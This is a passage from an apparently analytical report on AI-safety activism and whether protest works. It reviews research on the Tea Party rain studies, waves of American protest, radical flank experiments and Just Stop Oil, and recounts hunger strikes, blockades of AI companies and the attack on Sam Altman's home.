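Leicht instead proposes separate organisations, each representing a particular group on an issue its members already care about. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by supporting laws against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Unions could do the same for work, and artists for copyright. Such groups would be hard for other causes to capture, because their members joined for one specific purpose. AI safety organisations could still ask these groups for help in particular fights, and would be harmed less by a scandal at one of them.

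This plan addresses the complaint about astroturfing better than it addresses catastrophic risk. A law against abusive images can pass without anyone testing whether an AI system would deceive its developers. Supporters of narrow campaigns hope that narrow laws will lead to broader ones, and Britain offers some encouragement. After a coroner found that online content had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a British schoolgirl, campaigners helped to win the Online Safety Act. The Act covers far more than the harm that prompted it and lets ministers add new priority offences. Testing and incident reporting for AI products that children use might expand similarly, but no country has yet turned a child-safety law into a rule about losing control of AI.

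The October walkout mixed the two approaches. Nurses, teachers and climate campaigners kept their own organisations and issues, as Leicht recommends, but backed the kind of sweeping demand he thought only a movement would make. Their members already pay dues or volunteer for other reasons, so an AI safety donor did not have to recruit them. But those members can lose interest in AI without leaving their organisations, and their leaders would then have little reason to keep asking for a freeze.

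## What protest does to public opinion, votes and laws

The nurses, teachers and students who joined the October walkout could have spent the day phoning their representatives instead. Whether the walkout was the better choice depends on what protest achieves, which is hard to measure because protests tend to happen where opinion is already moving. Suppose a city holds a large march against AI and then elects a candidate who wants a pause. The march may have won voters over, but a city full of worried people is more likely to hold a march, and it might have elected the same candidate anyway.

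Comparing places that had large protests with places that had small ones therefore proves little. Researchers need something unrelated to politics that changes the size of a protest, and several have used rain.

### Rain on the Tea Party

The Tea Party was an American conservative movement that opposed taxes and big government. It held its first large national protest on 15 April 2009, the day tax returns were due. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended more than 500 rallies. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared counties where it rained that day with counties where it stayed dry.

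Counties that are usually wetter in April may also vote differently. The researchers therefore used weather records from 1980 to 2008 to estimate each county's chance of getting at least a tenth of an inch of rain on an April day, and compared counties with similar chances. Among those counties, rain on the day of the rallies was a matter of luck. As a check, the researchers tested whether rain that day predicted the results of the 2008 elections, which had already happened, and found that it did not.

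On average, 0.16% of a county's population turned out, and rain cut that by about half, or 0.082 percentage points. This gave the researchers two sets of similar counties, one of which had much bigger rallies by chance. If rain that day could affect later politics only by shrinking the rallies, any later difference between the two sets of counties came from the rallies.

In the 2010 elections to the House of Representatives, the share of the population voting Republican was 1.04 percentage points higher in the dry counties. Dividing this by the 0.082-point difference in the share of the population protesting gives roughly 12.6 extra Republican votes for every extra protester. The number of Democratic votes hardly changed, so the rallies seem mainly to have brought out Republicans who would otherwise not have voted.

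Members of Congress responded as well. The American Conservative Union, a pressure group, scored them on 24 selected votes in 2010. Members from districts with dry rallies took the conservative side on about one more of these votes than members from districts with wet rallies. Democratic members from dry districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire before the election.

One protester is unlikely to persuade a dozen people in an afternoon. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies worked by starting local groups. Counties that stayed dry on rally day had about 13% more Tea Party organisers a year later, gave more money to the movement, and had roughly twice the turnout at the 2010 rallies. Other researchers interviewed activists and found that many local organisers had first met at a rally.

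The effect of crowd size on politicians' votes did not fade, which suggests that politicians were not just treating a big crowd as a sign of what voters wanted. Rain can shrink a crowd without changing local opinion, so politicians who had misread the turnout would have corrected the mistake as better information arrived. The lasting effect is good evidence for PauseAI's emphasis on organising, because a march where nobody exchanges phone numbers would miss much of the benefit.

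### How far to trust the rain

The calculation assumes that rain affects politics only by changing how many people attend the rallies. Madestam and colleagues admit that a wet rally may also be less inspiring for those who attend, and that reporters may stay away. In rainy areas, local newspapers published about one article fewer on the Tea Party that week, a drop of 20 to 25%. The estimate of 12.6 votes may therefore include some of the effect of press coverage. Mellon, in *Rain, rain, go away*, searched the social science literature and found 194 possible ways for weather to break this assumption.

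Neighbouring counties also share weather and politics, so 2,758 counties are not 2,758 independent tests. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) found that when both rainfall and the outcome followed regional patterns in simulations, standard tests could detect a nonexistent effect in up to 99% of cases.

Researchers can check such a result by repeating the analysis with rain on days without protests. According to Dickens's *Do Protests Work?*, a review of the best studies of this kind, the Tea Party researchers tried 627 other dates and found that rain on almost none of them had as large an apparent effect. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests did worse on this test. Rain in six of the nine other periods tried also seemed to predict the presidential vote. The researchers suggested this was because a wet June often follows a wet spring, but Dickens left the study out of the review's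 combined estimate.

Dickens combined results from the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, and estimated that good weather for a protest moved votes or support by an average of 1.59 percentage points. Because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, Dickens then added one imaginary study with no effect for each real one, which lowered the estimate to 0.80 points. This caution is more convincing because Dickens donated to PauseAI US in 2024 and admits to preferring the conclusion that protests work. All of the protests were large, nationwide and American, so the estimate may not apply to a protest of a few hundred people in London.

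### Fourteen waves of protest

Researchers who study only movements that became famous and powerful, such as the Tea Party, will probably overestimate what the average protest achieves. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, tried to avoid this by studying every major wave of American protest from 2017 to 2022 for which they had suitable data.

The study searched about 110,000 events recorded by the Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks American protests, for sudden jumps in activity on a subject. It found 14 waves, on issues such as gun control, immigration, climate change and racism. All 14 leaned left. The first Women's March, in January 2017, drew more than 4 million people, while protests against a possible war with Iran in 2020 drew fewer than 30,000.

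An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, explains how they measured the effects. They collected tweets and Google searches, and used several surveys, one of which interviewed about 1,000 adults every day for a year and a half. They then made three comparisons:

- The whole country just before and just after each wave began. This can confuse the effect of a protest with the effect of the news that provoked it.
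- The same comparison for only the six waves that no particular event had set off.
- Counties with many protesters and counties with few. This misses any effect that reached the whole country through television or the internet.

Tweets and searches about a subject rose sharply when a wave of protests began, but returned to normal within two weeks. Policy opinions and voting intentions hardly changed. In the revised version, Gethin and Pons also looked at election results and bills that politicians proposed and passed, and again found minimal effects.

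The protests after a police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020 were the exception. They increased support for the Democratic Party and led to more legislative activity on racial issues. The Women's Marches of 2017 and 2018 and the 2018 March for Our Lives, against gun violence, all had more recorded participants, so size alone cannot explain this. Gethin and Pons think protest that breaks the usual rules has more impact than orderly demonstrations. In the earlier version they also suggested that exceptional news coverage might explain the effect. A single exception among 14 waves is not enough to show which explanation is right.

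George Floyd's murder may also have changed people's minds. *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence* (Reny and Newman, 2021) found that racial attitudes became more liberal across the country after his death, but no more so in areas with many protests than in areas with few.

Gethin and Pons found that protests generally did not cause a political backlash unless they became violent. Organisers of a peaceful march for an AI pause therefore have more reason to worry that it will have no effect than that it will turn the public against them.

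Some researchers have found small effects on opinion outside the United States. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) describes a study by Brehm and Gruhl that found Germans were 1.2% more likely to say they were concerned about the climate in the two weeks after a climate protest. The fund pays for climate protests, so it has an interest in such findings, but this effect is small enough to be consistent with the American results.

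### Black-led protest in the 1960s

The political scientist Omar Wasow studied how Black-led protests affected presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He compared counties within 100 miles of a recent protest with similar counties farther away. Among counties that were at least 90% white, the Democratic share of the vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points near nonviolent protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points near protests where the participants used violence.

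Wasow used rain to test the result for violent protest. In April 1968, 137 violent protests followed the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain in the week after the killing kept some people off the streets, and Wasow used this to estimate that violent protest lowered the Democratic vote share in mostly white counties by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier or later that month, when there were few protests, had no such effect.

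He then simulated the 1968 election 10,000 times without those protests. Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Richard Nixon, won about three quarters of the simulations. Wasow had no similar natural experiment for nonviolent protest, so the evidence that it helped the Democrats is weaker.

He thinks newspapers carried the effect to voters who had never seen a protest. After nonviolent protests, more front-page headlines were about civil rights, and after violent ones, more were about riots. Public attention could also shift quickly. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% by the middle of 1963, then fell almost as fast.

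### More votes or better votes

Protesters against the Vietnam War wanted Congress to vote on the war and to vote for peace, but the tactics associated with more votes on the war were not the ones associated with votes for peace. McAdam and Su's *The War at Home* found this by comparing antiwar protests reported in The New York Times with votes in Congress from 1965 to 1973.

McAdam and Su found that after Vietnam War protests involving violence or property damage, Congress was more likely to vote for peace but voted on the war less often. After large, peaceful demonstrations, it voted more often but was less likely to choose peace. McAdam and Su call their results somewhat mixed, and they had no random factor, such as rainfall on protest days, to help rule out other causes.

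Still, their study shows why the choice of measure matters. A peace movement that wins four out of ten congressional votes on a war has a lower success rate than one that wins three out of four, but it has one more victory. Similarly, a march might help bring the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act to a vote that it then loses. The bill's supporters could count that as progress if the vote shows them which members to try to persuade.

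### When protest amplifies existing support

Many researchers think protest changes laws mainly when the public or politicians in power already favour the change. On this view, protest mostly amplifies existing support. A legislator who already wants to regulate AI can use a march to persuade colleagues that the issue wins votes. A legislator who opposes regulation has less to gain from the march, because the marchers would probably vote for somebody else.

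Petrow studied American protests from 1972 to 1995 in *The Role of Social Movements in the Macro Political System*. Left-wing protest moved public opinion further to the left when more voters were Democrats, and had more influence on votes in Congress when more members were Democrats. It affected laws only indirectly, through public opinion and the Senate. Only the protests with the very largest attendance made a substantial difference.

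Petrow combined protests on all subjects because he expected movements with similar politics to rise and fall together. This makes it easier to detect a general effect, but an organiser cannot learn from it whether a march about one issue will produce a law about that issue.

The response to protests over policing fits the amplification idea fairly well. After Floyd's death, liberals changed their views considerably while conservatives barely changed theirs, according to Reny and Newman. Congress passed no police reform, but many states did. *The Politics of Police Reform in the States* calls this a "quiet revolution" and describes policing policy as increasingly tied to national party divisions.

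Something similar had happened after earlier protests. Political Science Now's *Will the Recent Black Lives Matter Protests Lead to Police Reform?* reports that major newspapers published 14 times as many articles about policing in 2014 as in 2013. State legislatures passed three times as many police reform bills in 2014 as in 2013, and 12 times as many in 2015. These are correlations, and the police killings that caused the protests could also have moved legislators directly. Most of the legislation passed in the states, so campaigners who looked only at Congress would have missed it.

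The Tea Party is harder to explain as amplification, because Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency in 2009. Its supporters overcame this obstacle partly by changing who held office. Left-wing protests have sometimes done the same. Gillion and Soule studied local protests and every congressional election from 1960 to 1990. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Protests Can Swing Elections* (2018) reports that left-wing protests encouraged Democratic challengers to run, but conservative protests did not have the same effect on Republican challengers.

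Protest's tendency to amplify existing views is fairly good news for AI campaigners, since most Americans already want slower development and Democrats will control the next Congress. Marches are likely to help most when aimed at sympathetic legislators, including those in the states. They are less likely to move President Trump, who could veto a federal pause.

### Gamson's challengers and the 3.5% rule

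Other researchers have studied whole movements instead of single protests and counted how many succeeded. In a 1975 book, the sociologist William Gamson examined 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate representative of the people it spoke for, and whether those people gained new advantages. About half of the groups won new advantages. Groups that tried to replace their opponents usually failed.

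Gamson also found that groups which used violence did better than average, but there were only eight of them, and he thought violence worked only where the public already excused it. The groups he studied operated before television could show violence to a national audience, which may be why his finding differs from Wasow's.

Gamson's measures need care when applied to AI. PauseAI would gain acceptance in his sense if officials gave it a seat on an advisory committee, even if companies went on training larger models.

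Campaigners often quote the 3.5% rule, which comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world since 1900 and found that about 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. Later research found exceptions, including an uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011, and Chenoweth has warned against treating the figure as a law.

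In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people, roughly three times the turnout for the first Women's March. In Britain it is about 2.4 million, but the largest AI marches there have drawn hundreds.

The campaigns behind the rule were trying to overthrow a government or win independence for a territory. They could succeed when soldiers refused to shoot, officials stopped obeying orders and strikes closed down the economy. Campaigners for AI regulation need cooperation, which a crowd that can bring down a president cannot provide. Officials have to write the rules and enforce them for years, companies have to comply, and a treaty also needs the consent of foreign governments.

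The rule also shares a problem with simple comparisons of marches and votes. Millions of people may join a campaign because the government is already collapsing, in which case the high turnout is partly a sign that it will fall.

A movement in a democracy does not need 3.5% of the population to take part. Even on the highest estimate, fewer than 0.3% of Americans attended the 2009 Tea Party rallies. But it is often harder to see what protest has achieved in a democracy. A correspondent quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on a statistics blog, named Eastern Europe in 1989 as a clear case of protest changing events, and found such cases harder to name in democracies.

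### Why the findings differ

These studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, partly because they cover different kinds of protest. Petrow found substantial effects only for the largest protests, but size does not guarantee an effect, since most of the very large waves in Gethin and Pons's study changed little. Even the smallest of their 14 waves was far larger than any AI march so far. An AI march is unlikely to impress politicians by its size, so its organisers should probably judge it by how many volunteers it recruits and what news coverage it gets.

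Novelty may explain some of the difference between the Tea Party and later movements. The 2009 rallies were the first big event in a new movement, and people who had never worked together met there. Turnout fell the following year, and one local activist said that after a big rally in Washington, "more of the same" felt anticlimactic. Between 2017 and 2022, Americans were used to protests, and many marchers probably already belonged to a group or knew others who did.

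A triggering event can attract protesters and change opinion at the same time. The Floyd protests followed a killing that millions of people had seen on video, while climate marches usually don't follow such an event. The protests after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 resemble the Floyd protests in this one respect, so researchers will find it just as hard to separate the effect of the marches from that of the news.

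Researchers can also reach different conclusions about the same protest by measuring different things. Gethin and Pons found that the 2017 Women's March had no consistent effect on political attitudes. But Larreboure and González, whose study Dickens reviewed, found that women candidates won about 2.5 percentage points more of the 2018 vote where the weather had favoured the march. Rain alone did not predict attendance, so they had an algorithm choose a combination of weather conditions, which makes their result less certain. In *Movement Analysis on the Fly*, Meyer (2021) uses the same march to argue that researchers miss many effects of protest when they study one outcome over a short period.

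The first Earth Day shows how long an effect can take to appear. Hungerman and Moorthy found that places with good weather on 22 April 1970 had more support for environmental spending in surveys from 1977 onwards, especially among people who had been under 20 at the time. Those places also had fewer birth defects in the 1980s, which the researchers attribute to less pollution. A poll taken a fortnight after Earth Day would probably have missed these effects. Short-term results matter more to people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

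## Disruptive protest and its effect on moderate groups

Most studies of protest look at crowds of thousands or millions, while AI marches draw a few hundred people. Some activists conclude that a movement this small has to do something harder to ignore, such as chaining an office door shut or going on hunger strike. Many of their allies fear that such tactics will also drive people away from the lawful groups.

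### The disrupters' case

Activists usually turn to disruption after milder methods fail. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes campaigners who keep sounding the alarm "just to receive a shrug of the shoulders". They then hold demonstrations, and when those achieve too little, some take direct action, such as sit-ins and blockades aimed at the organisations they hold responsible.

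Disrupters also argue that campaigners' behaviour should match the danger they describe. "We are in an emergency," Guido Reichstadter wrote in September 2025, two days into a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. "Let us act as if this emergency is real" (San Francisco Standard, *Hunger strikers on two continents call for an end to AI*, 2025). A year later, about two dozen people met for a picnic in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI to discuss slowing AI down (Marketplace, *Only in San Francisco*, 2026). Disrupters find it hard to reconcile that sort of response with a belief that everyone may die. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) also describes a gap between the urgency of AI safety advocates and their openness to drastic measures.

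The argument explains why a sincere person might make a sacrifice, but not which sacrifice would help. An enormous danger makes it more important to choose the tactic most likely to reduce it, whether that is a blockade or several years of meetings.

Disrupters don't expect to win over most people at first. Reichstadter told Morgan (2026) that he was looking for "a viable coalition of individuals who are willing to push back". Valerie Sizemore, a leader of the American group Stop AI, thinks nonviolent disruption also gives frightened people an alternative to violence.

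### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic for 30 days in 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. Within a week of his start, the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi and another protester, Denys Sheremet, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, to say publicly that the company would stop developing more advanced models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi told Dazed that he had looked for a demand Hassabis might accept within a couple of weeks. He fainted and stopped fasting on the advice of two doctors, while the others carried on.

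Morgan reported that technology and business news sites covered the strikes but that neither company responded publicly. Readers of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, disagreed about whether to support Reichstadter. One thought the strike would impress only people who already agreed with him and might encourage others to harm themselves. Another thought the forum's members were far too quick to conclude that hunger strikes don't work.

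Trazzi next helped organise a lawful march past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Nearly 200 people joined, and he called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Reichstadter took part. The fast may have helped Trazzi become known as an organiser, a benefit that is easy to miss if the fast is judged only by whether DeepMind gave in.

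The second round began on 23 November 2026, when Elliot Callender, aged 22, started posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside Anthropic. He had already spent more than a month demonstrating outside OpenAI. His main demand is that Anthropic stop recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI to build better AI. According to Davis, in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*, he also wants the company to stop training AI, spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and warn its users that AI might kill everyone. A second person joined the next day, and several others sat with them around a table of empty plates at Thanksgiving. Callender was still fasting on 2 December.

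Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reported that Callender told followers a strike of 40 days or more would be "bad press for Anthropic". Hunger strikes normally work this way, by leading the public to blame the person who could end the suffering and doesn't. They need a large audience and a demand that it would seem callous to refuse. Trazzi's demand for a conditional promise came closer to meeting that second condition than Callender's list did, since few onlookers would blame a company for refusing to give most of its money to lobbyists. Callender has also urged Californians to ask their governor for a legislative session on RSI, which the governor could grant without Anthropic's consent.

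### Stop AI's blockades

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and founded Stop AI in 2024. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI seeks a permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Techdirt notes that the group modeled itself on Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, two British climate groups known for disruption.

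On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue protesting on the pavement a few feet away. When they refused, officers cut the chain and cited them, according to CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) separates climate protests that obstruct the target, such as occupying a coal plant, from symbolic ones that seek publicity, such as throwing soup at a painting. A blockade of an AI company resembles obstruction but works mostly as publicity. OpenAI's models run in distant data centres, so blocking its offices delays employees but slows the technology very little.

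One of the protesters, a retired teacher called Wynd Kaufmyn, stood trial in 2026. Stop AI had said the trial would be the first time ordinary jurors considered the threat of extinction. Kaufmyn argued that she had acted out of necessity, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for her, but the jury convicted her on all four counts. The judge later dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. Jurors have to apply a strict legal test, so their verdict is weak evidence of whether they feared AI.

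Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August. The court sentenced her to 14 days, of which she had to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ* described this as the first jail sentence linked to an anti-AI protest. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher, said history might remember her as the "Rosa Parks of AI risk".

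The sentence got the case into newspapers as far away as India, but the group remained small. About 20 protesters came to its press conference after the sentencing. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that it had struggled to attract support in San Francisco even as public anger about AI grew. Kaufmyn said the group was turning its attention from company executives to the city's legislators.

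Stop AI blocked Anthropic's entrance on 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading, and police arrested four of the blockaders. Earlier that day, more than 100 people had attended a lawful rally there against RSI, where the speakers included Jacob Coxon and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* gave more space to the rally's arguments than to the arrests. Two articles are a small sample, but the blockade doesn't seem to have overshadowed the moderates' message that day.

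### Pull the Plug, and PauseAI's objection

Pull the Plug uses a milder kind of disruption. Formosa Deportiva describes four members meeting in a bar to plan their interruption of a technology dinner, then posting the video on Instagram. A month earlier, another member had climbed on a chair at a packed AI conference in London and made a speech. The clip received 153,000 likes and the Washington Post picked it up. Nobody had to block a road or damage anything, and the speaker got her own words across, which most blockades fail to do.

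One of the four members who planned the dinner protest had glued herself to roads in climate protests. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told the same reporter that direct action like that is "extremely counterproductive". He expects it to provoke "an immune response" from the rest of society and to let AI companies turn the public against the movement by calling its members criminals.

However, PauseAI has done some work with the disrupters. Its British chapter organised the February 2026 march with Pull the Plug, and Joseph Miller called it a great success of coalition building. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the crowd in the thousands, many times PauseAI's own count (2026). Pull the Plug calls itself non-violent and planned another London march for 5 December, open to any organisation concerned about AI.

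### The activist's dilemma

Fournes and the disrupters may both be right about part of the problem. In 2020 the psychologists Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff described an "activist's dilemma," in which protests extreme enough to get attention also tend to reduce public support for a movement. Quiet protests avoid this, but few people hear about them.

In 2025 experiments on climate protest, Jarren Nylund and colleagues asked 178 psychology students in Australia and 511 people in Britain to read about either a peaceful rally with placards or a protest in which activists blockaded and spray-painted a building. In both countries, readers judged the blockaders more immoral than the rally's participants and supported them less. But in the British experiment, which asked more detailed questions, reading about the blockade also left people more concerned about climate change and more willing to act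 on it, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

The researchers also varied the target, using either a fossil fuel company's headquarters or a shop. They expected readers to be more forgiving when activists targeted the company, but the choice of target made no difference. Stop AI therefore cannot assume that people will excuse a blockade because it inconveniences OpenAI's staff instead of commuters. Nylund thinks the cause itself escaped damage partly because concern about climate change is well established. Concern about superintelligence is newer and may be easier to weaken.

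### Helping the group next door

People who dislike disrupters but still care about the cause may support a more moderate group instead. This is the positive version of the radical flank effect. Feinberg and Willer, who also studied the activist's dilemma, tested it with Brent Simpson in the animal rights experiment described earlier and in another about climate change. The two experiments had 2,772 participants in total.

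In the climate experiment, 1,656 people first read about an invented group called Climate Action Today. Some read that it held marches and teach-ins, while others read that it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully. The table gives average support for this moderate group on a scale from 0 to 100.

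| Tactics of the first group | First group wants a 15-year phase-out | First group wants an end within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Marches and teach-ins | 68.4 | 70.2 |
| Property damage and stone-throwing | 73.5 | 72.8 |

Across both aims, the moderate group scored 73.2 when the other group used radical tactics and 69.3 when the other group was peaceful. Participants were also a little more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions. Simpson and colleagues think that stone-throwing made the moderate group look reasonable by contrast, so people identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats reacted in the same way. Support for climate policy did not fall, but the stone-throwing group lost a good deal of support.

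The gain of about four points is small, since individual answers typically varied by about 28 points. The design also favoured a gain, because people read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast easy to notice. With weeks in between, they might remember only that climate activists throw stones. In the comparison condition, the second group was also peaceful, so the result doesn't show whether a moderate group would do better alongside a radical group or on its own.

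### Does demanding a pause help modest bills?

Campaigners often hope that a sweeping demand will make smaller ones look reasonable. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, says campaigners should shift the range of policies people consider politically acceptable (the Overton window) until a pause is plausible, even if governments end up choosing something else. On this view, PauseAI helps supporters of a reporting law simply by asking for more than they do.

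The experiments do not support this idea. Ending fossil fuels within a year is about as extreme as a climate demand can get, yet it changed support for the moderate group by less than two points in either row of the table, well within chance. In the animal rights experiment, a radical aim made people identify slightly more with the moderate group, but did not increase their support for it. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders pay more attention to a group's actions than to its demands.

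PauseAI combines a sweeping demand with lawful tactics, and in the experiment that combination did almost nothing for the moderate group. By this logic, Insulate Britain, which combined a narrow demand with unlawful tactics, would have done more for its allies.

The idea could still be true of politicians. The participants were members of the public rating an organisation, whereas a senator has to choose between bills. She might vote for mandatory testing to head off the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, even if the ban's supporters haven't made testing seem more sensible to her. Similarly, Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown law in November 2026, two months after the ban bill appeared. The bill may have prompted him, but so may the hacking incident, the resignations and the election. People may also get used to a demand after hearing it for years, which an experiment lasting a few minutes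 can't detect.

### Just Stop Oil

Researchers looked for the radical flank effect outside the laboratory by surveying a panel of 1,415 people in Britain about Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads and interrupted sporting events to demand an end to new oil and gas licences. They reported in the Big Issue that people who became aware of a Just Stop Oil protest were more likely to support Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The effect was very small, and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice a protest, so it may have another explanation. For example, someone who starts paying attention to climate news may hear more about both groups.

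In a longer study, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) followed the group's coverage and reputation over three years. They found that Just Stop Oil received far more newspaper coverage than Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth or Extinction Rebellion. In April 2023, Extinction Rebellion held a march at least 100 times the size of Just Stop Oil's largest protest, but got less coverage than Just Stop Oil that month.

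But readers seldom learned what the group wanted. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of it, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. Many of the others thought it wanted to stop all use of fossil fuels at once. The sample was not representative, but press coverage also focused more on the disruption and less on the demand as the group became better known. In the Guardian, which was fairly sympathetic, 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022 clearly stated its demand. In June 2023, only two of 34 did.

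Only 16% of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably, but concern about climate change stayed high throughout its campaign. Articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, shortly after coverage of the group peaked, though the government was also promoting new licences at the time. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the campaign made the issue more salient but was neither effective nor counterproductive in changing opinion. This fits an earlier claim in Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) that there is little evidence that such tactics harm the wider movement.

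Protesters themselves fared worse. Courts sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison in July 2024. In a 2023 survey, only 29% of people wanted prison sentences for non-violent protesters who block a road, but most people in a 2024 survey approved of the sentences given to Just Stop Oil members. Politicians had already used the group to justify wider police powers, which also affect lawful marchers.

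AI campaigners can expect similar trouble with their message. "Stop AI" is easy to mistake for a demand to switch off every chatbot, much as "Just Stop Oil" misled people about petrol. Only 17 of 250 answers were correct, a poor result for a campaign that needs voters to ask for something specific.

### When the effect should reverse

Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit a moderate group gets from a radical one to shrink, and possibly turn into harm, if opponents persuade people that the two groups are the same or closely linked. They expect it to grow if the moderate group openly distances itself from the radical one. There was a hint of guilt by association in the climate experiment. Once the researchers controlled for how popular people thought the moderate group was, the radical group's tactics reduced support for the moderate group.

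British ministers tried to link the Labour Party to Just Stop Oil. Grant Shapps, then the energy secretary, called Labour the "political wing of Just Stop Oil" because it also opposed new oil and gas licences. Between May and July 2023 the public went from narrowly supporting a ban on new licences to opposing it, mostly because Conservative voters changed their minds. Berglund and colleagues think the government's case, especially its argument about energy independence, explains this shift better than the protests do. By February 2025 supporters of a ban again outnumbered opponents. Linking Labour to Just Stop Oil may have helped the government briefly, mainly among its own voters.

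Similar names make this easier for opponents, and shared funders can too. Stop AI's name adds to the existing confusion between PauseAI and PauseAI US. Goldman reports that PauseAI's largest single funder is the Future of Life Institute, so an opponent could use a scandal at PauseAI against the institute's other campaigns. Pull the Plug has an anonymous donor, and no moderate group can prove that it doesn't share that donor.

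The effect of violence is harder to assess. In both experiments the fictional activists used or advocated violence, and the moderate groups still gained support. But participants only read a simple description of two unrelated groups, with no frightened victims and no politician demanding a crackdown. Wasow's findings on the 1960s suggest that violent protest can move votes towards the other side. Violence may therefore make a moderate group look better while the party that supports its bill loses the election. Anton Leicht fears that experts would be blamed for what protesters do, in which case the moderate group would not look better either.

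### The threat to OpenAI and the attack on Sam Altman's home

AI campaigners faced this problem in November 2025. Under a newly elected leader, Matthew Hall, Stop AI had begun talking about jobs and surveillance as well as extinction. According to Morgan, Kirchner was apparently frustrated by the change. He walked out of a meeting and later asked for access to the group's funds. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head. Hall recalled Kirchner saying that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner then disappeared.

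OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside. Goldman reported that callers had told police Kirchner was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". In Morgan's account, however, a member of Stop AI alerted the police as a precaution, and the group knew of no specific threat. Stop AI expelled Kirchner and restated its commitment to nonviolence, and PauseAI said it had no connection with him. People who knew him said he had been under great strain and feared that AI would harm his sister.

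On 10 April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The bomb set fire to the gate but injured nobody. About an hour later the man allegedly tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to SoylentNews. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* reported that three days before the attack, someone fired 13 shots into the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note reading "No Data Centers".

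The suspect in the Altman case had joined PauseAI's public chat server two years earlier and written 34 messages there. PauseAI said none of them explicitly called for violence, although in one from December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned. When the group answered yes, he stopped posting. Both organisations condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

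As far as anyone knows, these denials were true, but Goldman's headline still named both groups. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety campaigners, accepted that Elmore never advocated violence but argued that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people. Her argument is a more serious challenge than a complaint about blockades, because it applies equally to a lawful march, a bestselling book and a briefing for MPs. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it is a mistake to blame such attacks on the mere existence of groups that want regulation, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself contribute to violence.

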